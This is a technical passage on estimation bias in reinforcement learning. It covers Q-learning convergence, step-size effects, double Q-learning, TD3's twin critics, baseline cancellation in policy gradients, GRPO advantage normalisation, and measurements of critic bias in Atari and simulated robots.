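In 1992, Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning converges to the true optimal values with probability one as the number of updates goes to infinity. The overestimation described above concerns estimates after finitely many updates, so it does not contradict the theorem.

The theorem assumes a finite table with one entry for each pair of state and action, bounded rewards, and a discount factor below 1. The proof also covers undiscounted problems if every policy eventually reaches an end state. The learner must keep trying every action in every state forever. As in the theorems for asymmetric updates, the step sizes on successive visits to each pair must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. Tsitsiklis gave another proof in 1994, which treats Q-learning as a case of stochastic approximation, a general method for solving equations with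 noisy samples. His proof allows more freedom in the order of the updates.

A step size of 1/n on the nth visit meets both conditions, and so does 1/n^0.75. A constant step of 0.1 fails the second condition because its squares add up to infinity. Steps of 1/n² fail the first because they add up to only about 1.64, so the estimate may stop changing before it reaches the true value. Here n has to count visits to that particular pair. If n counts all updates to the table, and one pair is updated only at n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, that pair's steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2. The learner may then never learn the pair's value, even though it visits the pair infinitely often.

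Shrinking the step sizes removes the overestimation by removing the noise that causes it. With steps of 1/n, the standard deviation of the estimate for an action that ends the episode falls in proportion to 1/√n. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and ten such actions are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.154 after 100 tries of each action, and 0.015 after 10,000. The estimate for the state before them takes longer to correct because its running average still includes the early, inflated targets. If the learner updates it once per round of trying all ten actions, it is still too high by about 0.03 after 10,000 rounds. This excess also fades, because the step sizes sum to infinity and new targets eventually outweigh any old error.

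Bootstrapping alone can't sustain the error. With a maximum, as with an expectile, the largest error in the average targets is at most γ times the largest error in the table. Apart from the noise, which is dying out, each round of updates therefore pulls the largest error towards a smaller value.

The theorem does not limit how large the overestimate can become or how long it lasts. Fox and colleagues describe the early phase of learning in noisy problems as largely unlearning. They add that recovery is faster when the learner mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate, because it then visits overestimated states more often, and the extra data reduce both the noise and the overestimate. This requires a learner that gathers its own experience, so it does not happen when learning from a fixed set of recorded behaviour.

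Their correction replaces the maximum with the free energy of the estimates for actions drawn from a simple starting policy. At β = 0, the free energy is the plain average over actions, which underestimates the best action's value. As β grows, it approaches the maximum, which overestimates that value. Some β in between must therefore leave the target unbiased, but we can't tell which from this argument. Fox and colleagues increased β in proportion to the number of updates and chose the rate using short trial runs.

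### What constant step sizes leave behind

Most implementations use a constant step size because it is simple and speeds up early learning, but the noise in the estimates then never disappears. Suppose a state has ten actions, each ending the episode with a normally distributed reward of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learner picks among them at random. With a constant α, the standard deviation of each estimate settles at √(α/(2 − α)), which is 0.23 for α = 0.1. The highest of the ten estimates is then 0.35 on average, though every action is worth 0. The state leading to this one therefore keeps receiving inflated targets. Averaging that earlier state's estimates over a long period doesn't help, because the average converges to the inflated value. Reducing α to 0.01 lowers the excess to 0.11.

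Constant step sizes also cause a bias unrelated to the maximum, because a learner that moves through its environment collects correlated samples. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and sends the learner to a red room, and tails gives no reward and sends it to a blue room. The only exit from either room leads back to the machine and earns no reward. With γ = 0.9, each room is worth 2.37.

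But the learner always reaches the red room right after a reward has raised its estimate for the machine, and the blue room right after a failure has lowered it. Each room's target is γ times the estimate for the machine at that moment, so with α = 0.1, the red room's estimate averages 2.42 and the blue room's 2.32. If the learner drew its transitions independently at random instead of in the order of the walk, the timing of each room's updates would not depend on the coin, and both estimates would average 2.37.

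Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, describe both effects in general. They proved that with a small enough constant step, the estimates in a table settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation, whose average is

Q* + αB + smaller terms

Q* stands for the true optimal values. B is a set of numbers, one per table entry, that depends on the environment and the policy that collects the data. The smaller terms are of order α², up to logarithmic factors. For independent samples B is zero, but some bias from the smaller terms remains because the maximum is not a linear function of the estimates. Algorithms that only evaluate a fixed policy, and so take no maximum, have no bias with independent samples.

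Because the main term is proportional to α, combining two runs of the algorithm can cancel it. One runs the algorithm on the same data with step sizes α and 2α, averages the later estimates of each run, and subtracts the second average from twice the first. In the example of the two rooms, the false difference between them is 0.098 at α = 0.1 and 0.215 at α = 0.2. The combination reduces it to −0.019, about a fifth of its size at α = 0.1. Zhang and Xie tested the method on a row of three squares and on a slippery four-by-four grid. The remaining error of the averaged estimates was roughly proportional to the step size, and the combination reduced it. With two schedules of shrinking steps, the algorithm learned much more slowly at first, especially on the larger grid.

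Their formula assumes that each state has a single best action, so it doesn't cover exact ties, where taking the maximum causes the most overestimation. In the example with ten equal actions, dividing α by ten only divided the excess by about three, because with tied actions the excess is proportional to the noise, which is roughly proportional to √α. The cancellation also works less well there, and would lower the excess from 0.35 to 0.19. Near-ties should behave like exact ties until α is small enough that the noise is less than the difference between the actions' values.

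Lauand, Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2025), in *The case for and against fixed step-size*, studied a much wider class of algorithms and also found a bias proportional to the step size when the samples are correlated, with or without averaging. They recommend shrinking the step size over time for reinforcement learning, but argue that a constant step size may be better in ordinary optimisation. This recommendation makes sense when the aim is to estimate fixed values accurately. But a critic that has to follow a changing policy can't let its step size shrink to zero, because it would stop learning while its targets kept moving.

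### Separate bounds for positive and negative errors

These results concern the average error. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, bounds how fast errors disappear, separately for estimates that are too high and those that are too low. The analysis covers tabular Q-learning with a constant step size and independent samples.

Taking the maximum affects positive and negative errors differently. The maximum is never lower than the estimate for the truly best action, so a very low estimate for another action cannot pull the target below that estimate. Lee could therefore bound the negative errors with a single linear recursion that always follows an optimal policy. The bound for positive errors must allow for switching among all possible policies, because any action with an inflated estimate, even a poor one, can become the maximum and enter the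 target. The guaranteed rate of decay for this bound is the same as the rate for negative errors or slower.

Lee's example has one state and two actions, both of which earn nothing and return to the same state, so the true values are 0. The discount factor is 0.9 and the step size is 0.05. The first action makes up 90 per cent of the samples, and its estimate starts 20 too low. The second action's estimate starts 1 too high, so it supplies the maximum for both targets. This overestimate shrinks slowly because the second action's target is 0.9 times its own estimate, so each update corrects only a tenth as much of the error as the true target of 0 would, and because the action is sampled only one time in ten. Without sampling noise, the recursion removes the large negative error in about 69 updates but takes nearly 1,400 to halve the small positive one.

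Part of this contrast comes from uneven sampling. If the frequently sampled action starts too high and the rare one starts 20 too low, the positive error halves after about 154 updates and the negative error after about 132. If both actions start too low by the same amount, there is no positive error, and the negative errors shrink slowly because the maximum is also too low.

Lee notes that the gap is between two upper bounds, so a particular run may not show it. The analysis is not "a universal positive-bias theorem", and it doesn't prove that the average error is positive. With random samples, both bounds also have a floor proportional to √α, and they can't show that errors shrink below it. In the two-action example, the floor for positive errors is 163 times the floor for negative ones, which probably comes more from slack in the proof than from the behaviour of Q-learning. The analysis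 gives a reason why overestimates can be slow to disappear once they exist, but the proof that the maximum creates them is still the simpler argument about averages.

### When a network replaces the table

The convergence theorems do not cover neural networks, and the explanation of why Q-learning converges in a table does not apply to them either. In a table, more visits make an entry more accurate. A network of fixed size shares its parameters among all states, so some error may remain however much data it is trained on. Taking the maximum then continues to select positive errors.

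Long tasks require very accurate estimates because neighbouring states have almost the same correct value. Thrun and Schwartz considered a path to a goal worth 1, on which the learner already knows every value except the first. With five actions and a path of 60 steps, they expected Q-learning to fail for every choice of discount factor unless the errors stayed below about 0.0094. They called this a worst case, and it assumes independent errors, but a real network's errors are usually correlated.

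Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, calculated how much bias a single small update adds to a network's estimate. It is approximately

α × γ × (excess in the maximum) × (length of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how strongly the estimate responds to changes in the network's parameters. Its length is 1 for a table but varies between states in a network, so the same excess in the maximum can shift some estimates much more than others. The formula assumes that the errors average to zero before the update. Later updates start from estimates that are already too high, so they can add to the overestimation.

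Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger give a more general account of the build-up in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). A fitted network usually has some gap between its estimate and the average target. They show that the estimate equals the expected return plus the discounted sum of all the gaps that follow, where a gap is positive if the estimate is above its target. A constant gap again adds up to 1/(1 − γ) times its size. Gaps that vary around zero partly cancel, but they still make the estimate noisier, which creates new errors for the maximum to select.

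### Double Q-learning

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, removes the upward bias by separating two jobs that the maximum does at once, choosing an action and estimating its value. In ordinary Q-learning, the error that made an action look best is also part of the value that enters the target. Double Q-learning keeps two tables, A and B, and repeats the following steps:

1. Choose an action in state s, using both tables (van Hasselt averaged them and sometimes explored at random), and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
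2. Decide at random which table to update.
3. If it is A, find the action b* with the highest estimate for s′ in table A.
4. Look up the value of b* in table B, and move A's estimate for the original action towards r + γQ_B(s′, b*).

For an update of B, the tables exchange roles. Each transition updates only one table, so the two learn from different samples.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each table's estimate for each action is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Table A's highest estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so ordinary Q-learning would have an average target of 0.5. Table B's errors had no influence on which action was chosen, so its estimate for that action is still +1 or −1 with equal probability and averages 0, the correct value.

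The downward bias appears when the actions have different values. If B's estimates are unbiased and independent of A's choice, the average target equals the average true value of the actions A selects. Errors in A's estimates sometimes lead it to select a worse action, which lowers this average below the value of the best action. Van Hasselt proved that the average target is never too high, and that it is too low whenever A has any chance of selecting an action that isn't the best.

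The next table compares the two methods for two actions, with the same total amount of data. The errors are normal, with standard deviation s when all the data goes into one Q-table. Double Q-learning splits the data evenly between two Q-tables, so the errors in each have a standard deviation of √2 s.

| Difference between the true values | Bias of the plain maximum | Bias with two tables |
|---|---|---|
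| 0 | +0.56s | 0 |
| s | +0.20s | −0.31s |
| 2s | +0.05s | −0.32s |
| 3s | +0.01s | −0.20s |

Double Q-learning is more accurate than the plain maximum when actions are tied in value. Its advantage grows with the number of tied actions, and with ten the plain maximum is too high by 1.54s. When one of two actions is moderately better, the correction adds more error than it removes. Van Hasselt argued that double Q-learning is no less data-efficient because both tables help choose actions, but each table still gets fewer updates than a single table would.

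This bias is also temporary when the values are stored in tables and the step sizes shrink. As the noise disappears, a wrong action no longer has the highest value in A, and both tables converge to the optimal values. Van Hasselt proved this convergence under conditions close to those for Q-learning, but also required that both tables receive infinitely many updates.

### The minimum of two critics

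A robot that sets the torque of its motors has infinitely many actions, so it can't compare them one by one. An actor-critic method instead trains a policy to produce actions that the critic rates highly. Each update moves the policy towards actions with higher estimates, including estimates that are high by mistake, even though the critic's target contains no maximum.

Fujimoto and colleagues proved that this is enough to cause overestimation. Start from one policy and consider two small updates, one that follows the critic and one that follows the true values, which nobody knows in practice. The critic rates the first new policy at least as highly as the second. In truth, the second is at least as good as the first. So if the critic doesn't underrate the second policy on average, then

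critic's value of the first ≥ critic's value of the second ≥ true value of the second ≥ true value of the first

and the critic overrates, or at best correctly rates, the policy that training actually produces. The argument requires small updates, and it fails if the critic is already too pessimistic.

Separating choice from evaluation is harder here than with tables. Deep Q-learning usually keeps a second, slowly updated copy of the critic, called a target network, to stop the targets from moving too fast. Double DQN, an earlier deep-learning version of van Hasselt's idea, chooses actions with the current network and evaluates them with this copy. Fujimoto and colleagues found that this helped little in an actor-critic method, because the policy changes so slowly that the current network and its copy have nearly the same errors. Two separately trained critics worked better, but some overestimation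 remained because both learned from the same stored experience and each supplied targets for the other.

Their algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), therefore uses the lower of the two estimates:

target = r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the policy's action in s′. TD3 trains both critics towards the same target, but it trains the policy to raise the first critic's estimate, so the policy has probably inflated that estimate. The target uses the second critic's estimate instead whenever it is lower, so the target is never higher than it would be with the first critic alone. TD3 also updates the policy less often than the critics and adds a little noise to a′, so that narrow peaks in the critic's estimates have less influence.

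The effect of taking the minimum depends on how closely the critics' errors agree. Suppose again that two actions are equally good, that the first critic chooses between them, and that each critic's errors have standard deviation s. If the two critics have identical errors, the minimum changes nothing and the target is 0.56s too high. If their errors are independent, the target is 0.28s too low. The bias is zero at some level of agreement between these cases, but the method does not automatically find that level. If the policy has not exploited the first critic's errors at all, the minimum of two independent estimates is 0.56s too low, which is as large as the maximum's bias but in the opposite direction.

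Fujimoto and colleagues accepted the risk of underestimation because they considered it much less harmful than overestimation. A policy favors actions with inflated estimates, and those estimates then spread through the targets, but it avoids actions with estimates that are too low. Duan and colleagues object that taking the minimum "may introduce a considerable underestimation bias" and requires an additional network.

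Taking the minimum also makes the bias depend on uncertainty, because the lower of two estimates falls further below their average when the critics disagree more. This tends to steer TD3 toward states where its critics agree, which Fujimoto and colleagues consider an advantage because it makes policy updates safer. But disagreement between critics does not capture all the noise. If both critics learn from the same lucky reward, both estimates can be too high, in which case the minimum is too high as well.

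## When an error in the critic misleads the policy

A critic can have large errors without misleading the policy. In the corridor, an error in the current square's value cancelled on average when the policy updated, but an error in the next square's value did not. The cancellation follows from a theorem, and where the theorem does not apply, an error in the critic can make the policy favor the worse action.

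### Errors that cancel

A policy-gradient method samples an action a in state s, observes the return R, and changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

∇log π(a|s) × (R − b(s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability of the action, and ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in parameter space that raises its logarithm fastest. The baseline b(s) is a number that the method subtracts from the return, usually the critic's estimate. Averaged over actions, the baseline contributes

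Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) b(s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇log π = ∇π/π. The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline can move outside the sum only because it is the same for every action. For a language model that receives one reward per response, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) state this condition in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* as the baseline depending only on the prompt.

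Take a state with two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and a policy that chooses each half the time. The policy stores a number called a logit for each action, and raising an action's logit makes that action more probable. The expected gradient for the first action's logit is

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − b) − 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.4 − b) = 0.05

for any b. The baseline does change the variance. With b at the true average of 0.5, it takes 96 samples to bring the standard error down to half the gradient. With b = 0 it takes 196, and with b = 2 it takes 996.

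A critic that overestimates the chance of success also makes the advantages lopsided. With b = 0.9, a success has an advantage of +0.1 and a failure −0.9. Such errors distort the signal from a single response, as *Start Classifying* (2026) argues of PPO's learning signal in general, but they don't change the average direction of the policy update. A perfectly accurate critic produces equally lopsided advantages when the true chance of success is 0.9.

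The theorem is about the expected direction of one update. But each update changes the policy that generates the next batch, so extra noise can still affect where a long run ends up.

### Errors that bootstrapping lets in

Now suppose each action leads to a new state, worth 0.6 or 0.4, and the reward arrives one step later. With one-step targets (λ = 0), the critic's estimate for the new state replaces the return. If the estimate after the better action is 0.3 too low, the gradient is

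0.25 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.025

The policy now moves towards the worse action. If both estimates were 0.3 too low, the gradient would be 0.05 again.

Wang and colleagues show that in a language model, where each token leads to exactly one new state, a token's true advantage before the final step is the change in value it causes. An error in the estimated value of the text after the token is added is therefore also an error in the token's estimated advantage.

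Intermediate settings of λ mix the two cases. With a terminal reward, no discounting and n more states before the end, generalized advantage estimation rearranges to

Â_t = λⁿR + (1 − λ)(V_{t+1} + λV_{t+2} + … + λⁿ⁻¹V_{t+n}) − V_t

The last term is a baseline, so its errors cancel, but errors in the middle terms remain, with a total weight of 1 − λⁿ. In the example, n is 1, so the gradient is 0.05 − 0.075(1 − λ). It is negative when λ is below 1/3, and at λ = 0.95 it is 0.046, close to the correct value.

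That margin disappears in long episodes if the error persists. If the critic is 0.3 too low in every state that follows the better action, the gradient at λ = 0.95 becomes negative once there are 22 such states. With 100 of them, the actual reward has a weight of 0.006 and the gradient is back to −0.025. A λ that looks close to 1 may therefore offer little protection against the critic's error over a response of several thousand tokens.

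Wang and colleagues trained policies with λ at 1, 0.95 and 0, using segments of text instead of single tokens for λ = 0. Their more accurate critic gave better policies than the ordinary PPO critic at all three settings. At λ = 1, the gain can't come from removing bias in the expected gradient on fresh data, so it probably comes from lower variance or from parts of PPO that the theorem doesn't cover. *Start Classifying* reports that λ = 1 worked best for the policy update in its experiments.

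### Which errors can reverse a decision

Q-learning has no such protection, because it doesn't use sampled returns to choose actions. In the example, it picks the worse action if it overrates that action by more than 0.2 relative to the better one.

Methods such as TD3 move a continuous action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, so the slope of the error matters more than its size. For an action a, an error of 0.01 × sin(100a) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope ranges from −1 to 1, so it can reverse a true slope of 0.5. Using the lower of two critics' estimates does not guarantee that the slope is right.

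The effect of an error depends on what it varies with and on how the algorithm uses the estimate:

| Error in the estimate | Subtracted as a baseline | Used as a one-step target | Used to choose between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | Cancels | Cancels unless an action ends the episode | Cancels |
| Varies by state only | Cancels | Can reverse the decision | Cancels |
| Varies by action | Can reverse the decision | Can reverse the decision | Can reverse the decision |

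The exception in the first row arises because the value after an episode ends is fixed at zero, so the critic's offset does not apply there. Suppose the policy can stop for a certain reward of 0.5 or continue to a state worth 0.4. If the critic overestimates every state by 0.3, continuing appears to be worth 0.7, while stopping still earns 0.5. For a language model, the stopping action is the token that ends the response.

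An error in the critic reverses a choice between two actions only if it raises the worse action's estimated value, relative to the better one's, by more than the true difference between them.

### Where PPO departs from the theorem

The theorem holds exactly for a single update on fresh samples with unmodified advantages, but PPO usually makes several updates on each batch. It weights each sample by ρ, the action's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the batch. Clipping stops a sample with a positive advantage from contributing to the gradient once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and one with a negative advantage once ρ falls below 1 − ε, where ε is often 0.2. Clipping has no effect at the first update because every ρ is 1.

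In later updates, clipping can make the baseline matter because it removes some of the terms needed for the baseline to cancel. Suppose the two actions succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and earlier updates have raised the probability of choosing the first action from 0.5 to 0.61. Its ρ is now 1.22 and the other action's is 0.78. With ε = 0.2, PPO drops the first action's successes and the second action's failures. The remaining samples lower the first action's probability, with an average gradient of −0.048 for a baseline of 0 and −0.090 for a baseline of 0.9.

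Reusing a batch also breaks the cancellation, even without clipping. After the first update, the policy depends on the rewards in the batch, so the samples are no longer independent of the policy they update. Smaller steps reduce this effect because they change the policy less. A similar problem arises if the critic trains on a batch before the algorithm computes the batch's advantages. The critic's estimate for a state then contains part of the reward for the action it is used to evaluate, so the estimate no longer depends on the state alone.

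PPO implementations also commonly subtract the batch's mean advantage from each advantage and divide by the standard deviation. The subtraction removes any constant offset in the critic, but errors that vary by state increase the standard deviation, which shrinks the updates. Suppose every state in the batch offers the original choice between 0.6 and 0.4, and the critic is 0.5 too high in half of the states and 0.5 too low in the others. The standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.71, so the expected update shrinks by 29 per cent. In a large batch the standard deviation is nearly constant, so the average direction of the update hardly changes.

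### Group averages in place of a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became popular for training reasoning models, has no critic. It samples G responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline for all of them. This average includes each response's own reward, so it is not a function of the prompt alone. But a little algebra gives

r_i − (average of all G) = (G − 1)/G × (r_i − average of the others)

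Given the prompt, the other responses' rewards are independent of response i, so their average is a valid baseline. Including response i's own reward in the average therefore only multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G. In the two-action example with G = 8, the expected gradient falls from 0.05 to 0.044. Zhou and colleagues note that multiplying the learning rate by G/(G − 1) offsets this. They also prove that as G grows, using the others' average as the baseline gives a gradient as accurate as using the prompt's true value.

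GRPO usually also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a prompt's success rate is p, this division multiplies the prompt's gradient by about 1/√(p(1 − p)) when the group is large. According to Zhou and colleagues, Davis and Recht proved that GRPO therefore optimises an arcsine transformation of the expected reward.

The division can change the tradeoff between prompts, although it doesn't reverse the gradient for any one of these prompts. In groups of eight, it multiplies the expected gradient by 1.86 for a prompt with a 50 per cent success rate and by 2.61 for one with a 99 per cent success rate. A change that raised the first success rate by 1.2 percentage points and lowered the second by 1 point would improve the average, but after the reweighting the loss outweighs the gain.

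With more than two reward levels, dividing by the standard deviation can make the policy favour the worse action, even within a single prompt. Suppose action A always scores 1, while action B scores 20 one time in ten and otherwise 0, for an average of 2. In groups of two, the division turns any difference in score into advantages of +1 and −1. B scores lower than A in nine out of ten comparisons, so the policy moves towards A although B has twice the average score.

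### Claims of bias in group-relative advantages

Several recent papers report biased advantages in GRPO, but a biased advantage does not always bias the policy update. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, look only at groups that contain both right and wrong answers, since the others produce no gradient. They prove that the advantages in these groups are too low on average for hard prompts and too high for easy ones. They also state that the error averages zero over all groups.

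If a prompt has a 10 per cent success rate and responses are sampled in groups of eight, about 57 per cent of the groups are mixed, containing both successes and failures. The average reward in the mixed groups is 0.176 instead of 0.1, so their advantages are 0.076 too low. Almost all the other groups contain only failures, each with an advantage of 0 instead of −0.1. Averaged over all groups, the two errors cancel exactly. The average gradient in the mixed groups is 1.54 times the true gradient, because the other groups contribute no gradient.

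Yang and colleagues also find that correct answers to hard prompts get too little weight. In this example, the average advantage of such answers is 0.79 instead of 0.9, but almost all of that difference comes from the factor of 7/8, which applies equally to all prompts. The paper's correction gives hard prompts more weight and improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. Since the expected gradient had no bias against hard prompts to remove, the correction may work because the extra weight is itself useful.

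*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) studies tasks with several turns, where GRPO uses the value of the initial prompt as the baseline for every turn. It calculates that the advantage at a later turn is off by the rewards already earned plus the change in value since the start. Both quantities are fixed before the policy chooses its next action, so the error adds variance but doesn't bias the expected gradient. *CoRPO* (2025) criticizes the group average for comparing a response with its sampled peers instead of an absolute standard of correctness. For the same reason, replacing the average reward of the other responses with any standard fixed for each prompt would leave the expected gradient unchanged.

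When a reward model gives one response an extreme score, dividing by the standard deviation can bias the gradient, as the example with the score of 20 showed. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) is right that such a score can cause bias, but it attributes the bias to the shift in the group average, which makes the baseline more variable. That variability does not cause bias by itself.

*One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) samples responses under different strategies and adjusts the baseline for each strategy's subgroup. This adjustment can cancel if the strategy is part of the prompt that the policy trains on, because it then depends only on the state. If the policy has to learn which strategy to choose, the adjustment depends on an action and may not cancel. In the two-action example, subtracting 0.6 after the first action and 0.4 after the second would make the gradient zero.

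Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, show that because the advantages in a group add up to zero, responses outside the sample get no direct push up or down. They argue that this limits exploration. They also calculate that the absolute values of a prompt's advantages add up to 2G√(p(1 − p)), so prompts of medium difficulty get the most weight. Dividing by the standard deviation does not cause this, since without it the total would be 2Gp(1 − p), which favours those prompts even more.

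Yu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with ordinary GRPO, which raised its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 63.4 to 76.5 per cent. But the share of problems that it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 96.3 to 95.0 per cent. To give correct answers less weight, they also tried dividing the advantages of those answers by ten during training. The resulting model solved more problems than the ordinary GRPO model when it had many attempts, though training sometimes became unstable.

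With rewards of 0 and 1, this change is equivalent to raising the baseline and changing the step size. For example, in a group where half the answers are correct, the baseline rises from 0.5 to 0.91 and the step size is multiplied by 0.55. On fresh data, the expected gradient for each prompt therefore keeps its direction. However, the change gives easy prompts more weight relative to hard ones, and individual updates mostly make wrong answers less likely. The experiment does not separate these two effects, but it shows that a change can affect the outcome of training even if it preserves the expected gradient direction for each prompt.

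## Measured bias in games and simulated robots

Theory can show when a critic's errors mislead the policy, but researchers have to measure how large those errors become in a real training run and whether the critic's estimates are too high or too low. Games and simulated robots are well suited to this because researchers can run a policy as often as they like and see how much reward it earns.

### Comparing predictions with returns

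The standard measurement records the critic's estimate for each state and action along an episode and then adds up the discounted rewards that followed. The measured bias is the average, over many such points, of

Q(s_t, a_t) − (r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …)

The luck in single returns averages out over many episodes, and the comparison uses none of the critic's later estimates.

Errors of opposite sign can cancel in the average. A critic whose predictions are 50 too high in half of the states and 50 too low in the others has a measured bias of zero. Averaging the absolute errors prevents this but also counts randomness in the returns as error. If a return is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a perfect critic predicts 0.5 and has an absolute error of 0.5 every time.

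The measurement also covers only the actions that the policy takes. Suppose the critic correctly values the policy's usual action at 10, but values another action at 12 when its true value is 5. The measured bias is zero, yet the next update moves the policy towards the worse action.

The policy may also change during the test. In *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues (2021) compare each estimate with the return from the same training episode, which requires no extra simulation. But their policy keeps learning during the episode, so the later rewards come from newer policies. If the policy is improving, an accurate critic will seem to underestimate. Freezing the policy and running separate test episodes avoids this problem but requires more simulation. Running repeated continuations from the same state would require even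 more, but would give a reference value for each state instead of only an overall average.

Time limits also distort the comparison. Many robot simulations stop after 1,000 steps, while the critic learns values as if the robot kept going. If a robot earns 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the correct value is always 100, but the observed return with 100 steps left is only 63. Over a whole episode, a perfect critic would appear to overestimate by about 10 per cent. Dorka and colleagues leave out the last 100 steps of such episodes, which in this example reduces the false bias to about 4 per cent.

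### From Atari to simulated robots

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver measured overestimation in Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2016). They compared DQN, a deep Q-learning program that plays from the screen image, with Double DQN, which separates the choice of an action from its evaluation. At intervals during training, they averaged the network's highest action-value estimate at each step over 125,000 steps of play and compared these averages with the discounted returns that the trained policy earned. DQN overestimated, and in two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its score fell as its estimates rose. Double DQN's estimates stayed much closer to the returns. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, its median score over 49 games was 114.7, against 93.5 for DQN. Atari games are nearly deterministic, so most of the overestimation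 must have come from the network's own errors rather than from noisy rewards.

Fujimoto and colleagues made a similar comparison for simulated robots with continuous actions. They tested DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the single-critic algorithm on which they built TD3, on the one-legged Hopper and two-legged Walker2d. Over a million training steps, they repeatedly averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states. They estimated the true value from 1,000 episodes run with the current policy, starting from states in the stored experience. DDPG clearly overestimated the value on both robots, and taking the minimum of two critics removed most of the bias.

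They also compared the scores of TD3 and three variants on four robots, including a running robot called HalfCheetah and a four-legged one called Ant. The scores are averages over ten runs, and all four versions use the same networks and TD3's other two changes.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, with the minimum of two critics | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
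| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Two critics that evaluate each other's actions | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN version | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Removing the minimum cuts Ant's score by 80 per cent and the scores of Hopper and Walker2d by about 44 per cent. HalfCheetah's score rises slightly, but by less than the usual difference between runs. When Fujimoto and colleagues added only the minimum to their tuned version of DDPG, Ant's score rose from 564 to 3,819 but HalfCheetah's fell from 8,401 to 6,470. They plotted the bias only for Hopper and Walker2d, so the scores for Ant and HalfCheetah show the effect of a method rather than of a measured change in bias.

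Another of their experiments gives better evidence about the cause. They trained critics on Hopper with target networks, which are copies that follow the current critic, and varied how fast the copies followed. When the policy was fixed, the estimates settled at similar values at every speed, but when the policy learned from the critic, fast-moving copies made the estimates diverge. Both cases used bootstrapping, so the divergence required a policy that could move towards the critic's errors.

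Taking the minimum then became standard, but later researchers found that it could make estimates too low. In *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2023) measured the bias in ten runs of each of two simple variants of soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that also rewards the policy for acting somewhat randomly. The bias varied across tasks, stages of training, and even runs that differed only in random seed. They concluded that no fixed correction could be right throughout.

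### Experiments that change the noise

These measurements show that critics are biased, but not how much of the bias comes from noise in the rewards. Wagenbach and Sabatelli's grid experiment addresses this more directly, because each ordinary step earns −12 or +10 at random, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 11. The true value of the starting state is 0.36, which ordinary Q-learning overestimated at 14.75 and double Q-learning underestimated at −7.58.

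They then left the maximum in place and changed one other setting at a time. With a constant step size of 0.05 instead of a shrinking one, the estimate was only 0.095 too high. Replacing each reward with a moving average of past rewards,

r̂ := r̂ + (r − r̂)/70

made the estimate 1.42 too low. By the formula for a constant step size, this average reduces the standard deviation of the reward from 11 to about 0.93, so the maximum has much less noise to select from. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.6 left an overestimate of 1.25, but it also changed the correct value to −1.53, so the learner was solving a different problem.

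All three changes also raised the reward the learner earned. Wagenbach and Sabatelli call their results preliminary, and they picked the best settings after trying several on the same grid. The accuracy of the constant step size may also be partly luck. If the estimates start at 0, a slow learner looks accurate from the beginning because the correct value is close to 0.

In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) compared two targets on a small problem with a table of values and a separate policy. One was the Q-learning target. The other used the average estimate under the current policy, similar to the SARSA algorithm. They added normally distributed noise with a mean of zero to the estimates before computing each target.

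Learning was faster with the Q-learning targets, but the values settled above the optimal ones, while the noise had little effect with the SARSA targets. Because the same kind of noise entered both, the experiment isolates the maximum as the cause of the bias. However, it favors SARSA more than real training would, because the added noise was drawn anew each time and entered only the targets, so the policy had no lasting errors to exploit. A neural network's errors persist, and DDPG overestimated values even though its target contains no maximum.

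Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) used a similar kind of smoothing in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a separate estimator to predict the reward and used its prediction instead of the observed reward in the critic's target. This improved performance under several kinds of corrupted reward, with both tabular methods and neural networks. Such an estimator removes noise around the average but can't correct a biased average. If a faulty sensor reports 0 instead of 1 a tenth of the time, the estimator learns 0.9, so the critic's targets are steadier but still too low.

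### Pessimism as a setting to tune

The minimum of two critics is one point on a scale. As Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, point out, it equals the critics' average minus half the distance between them. One can therefore write

estimate = average − β × spread

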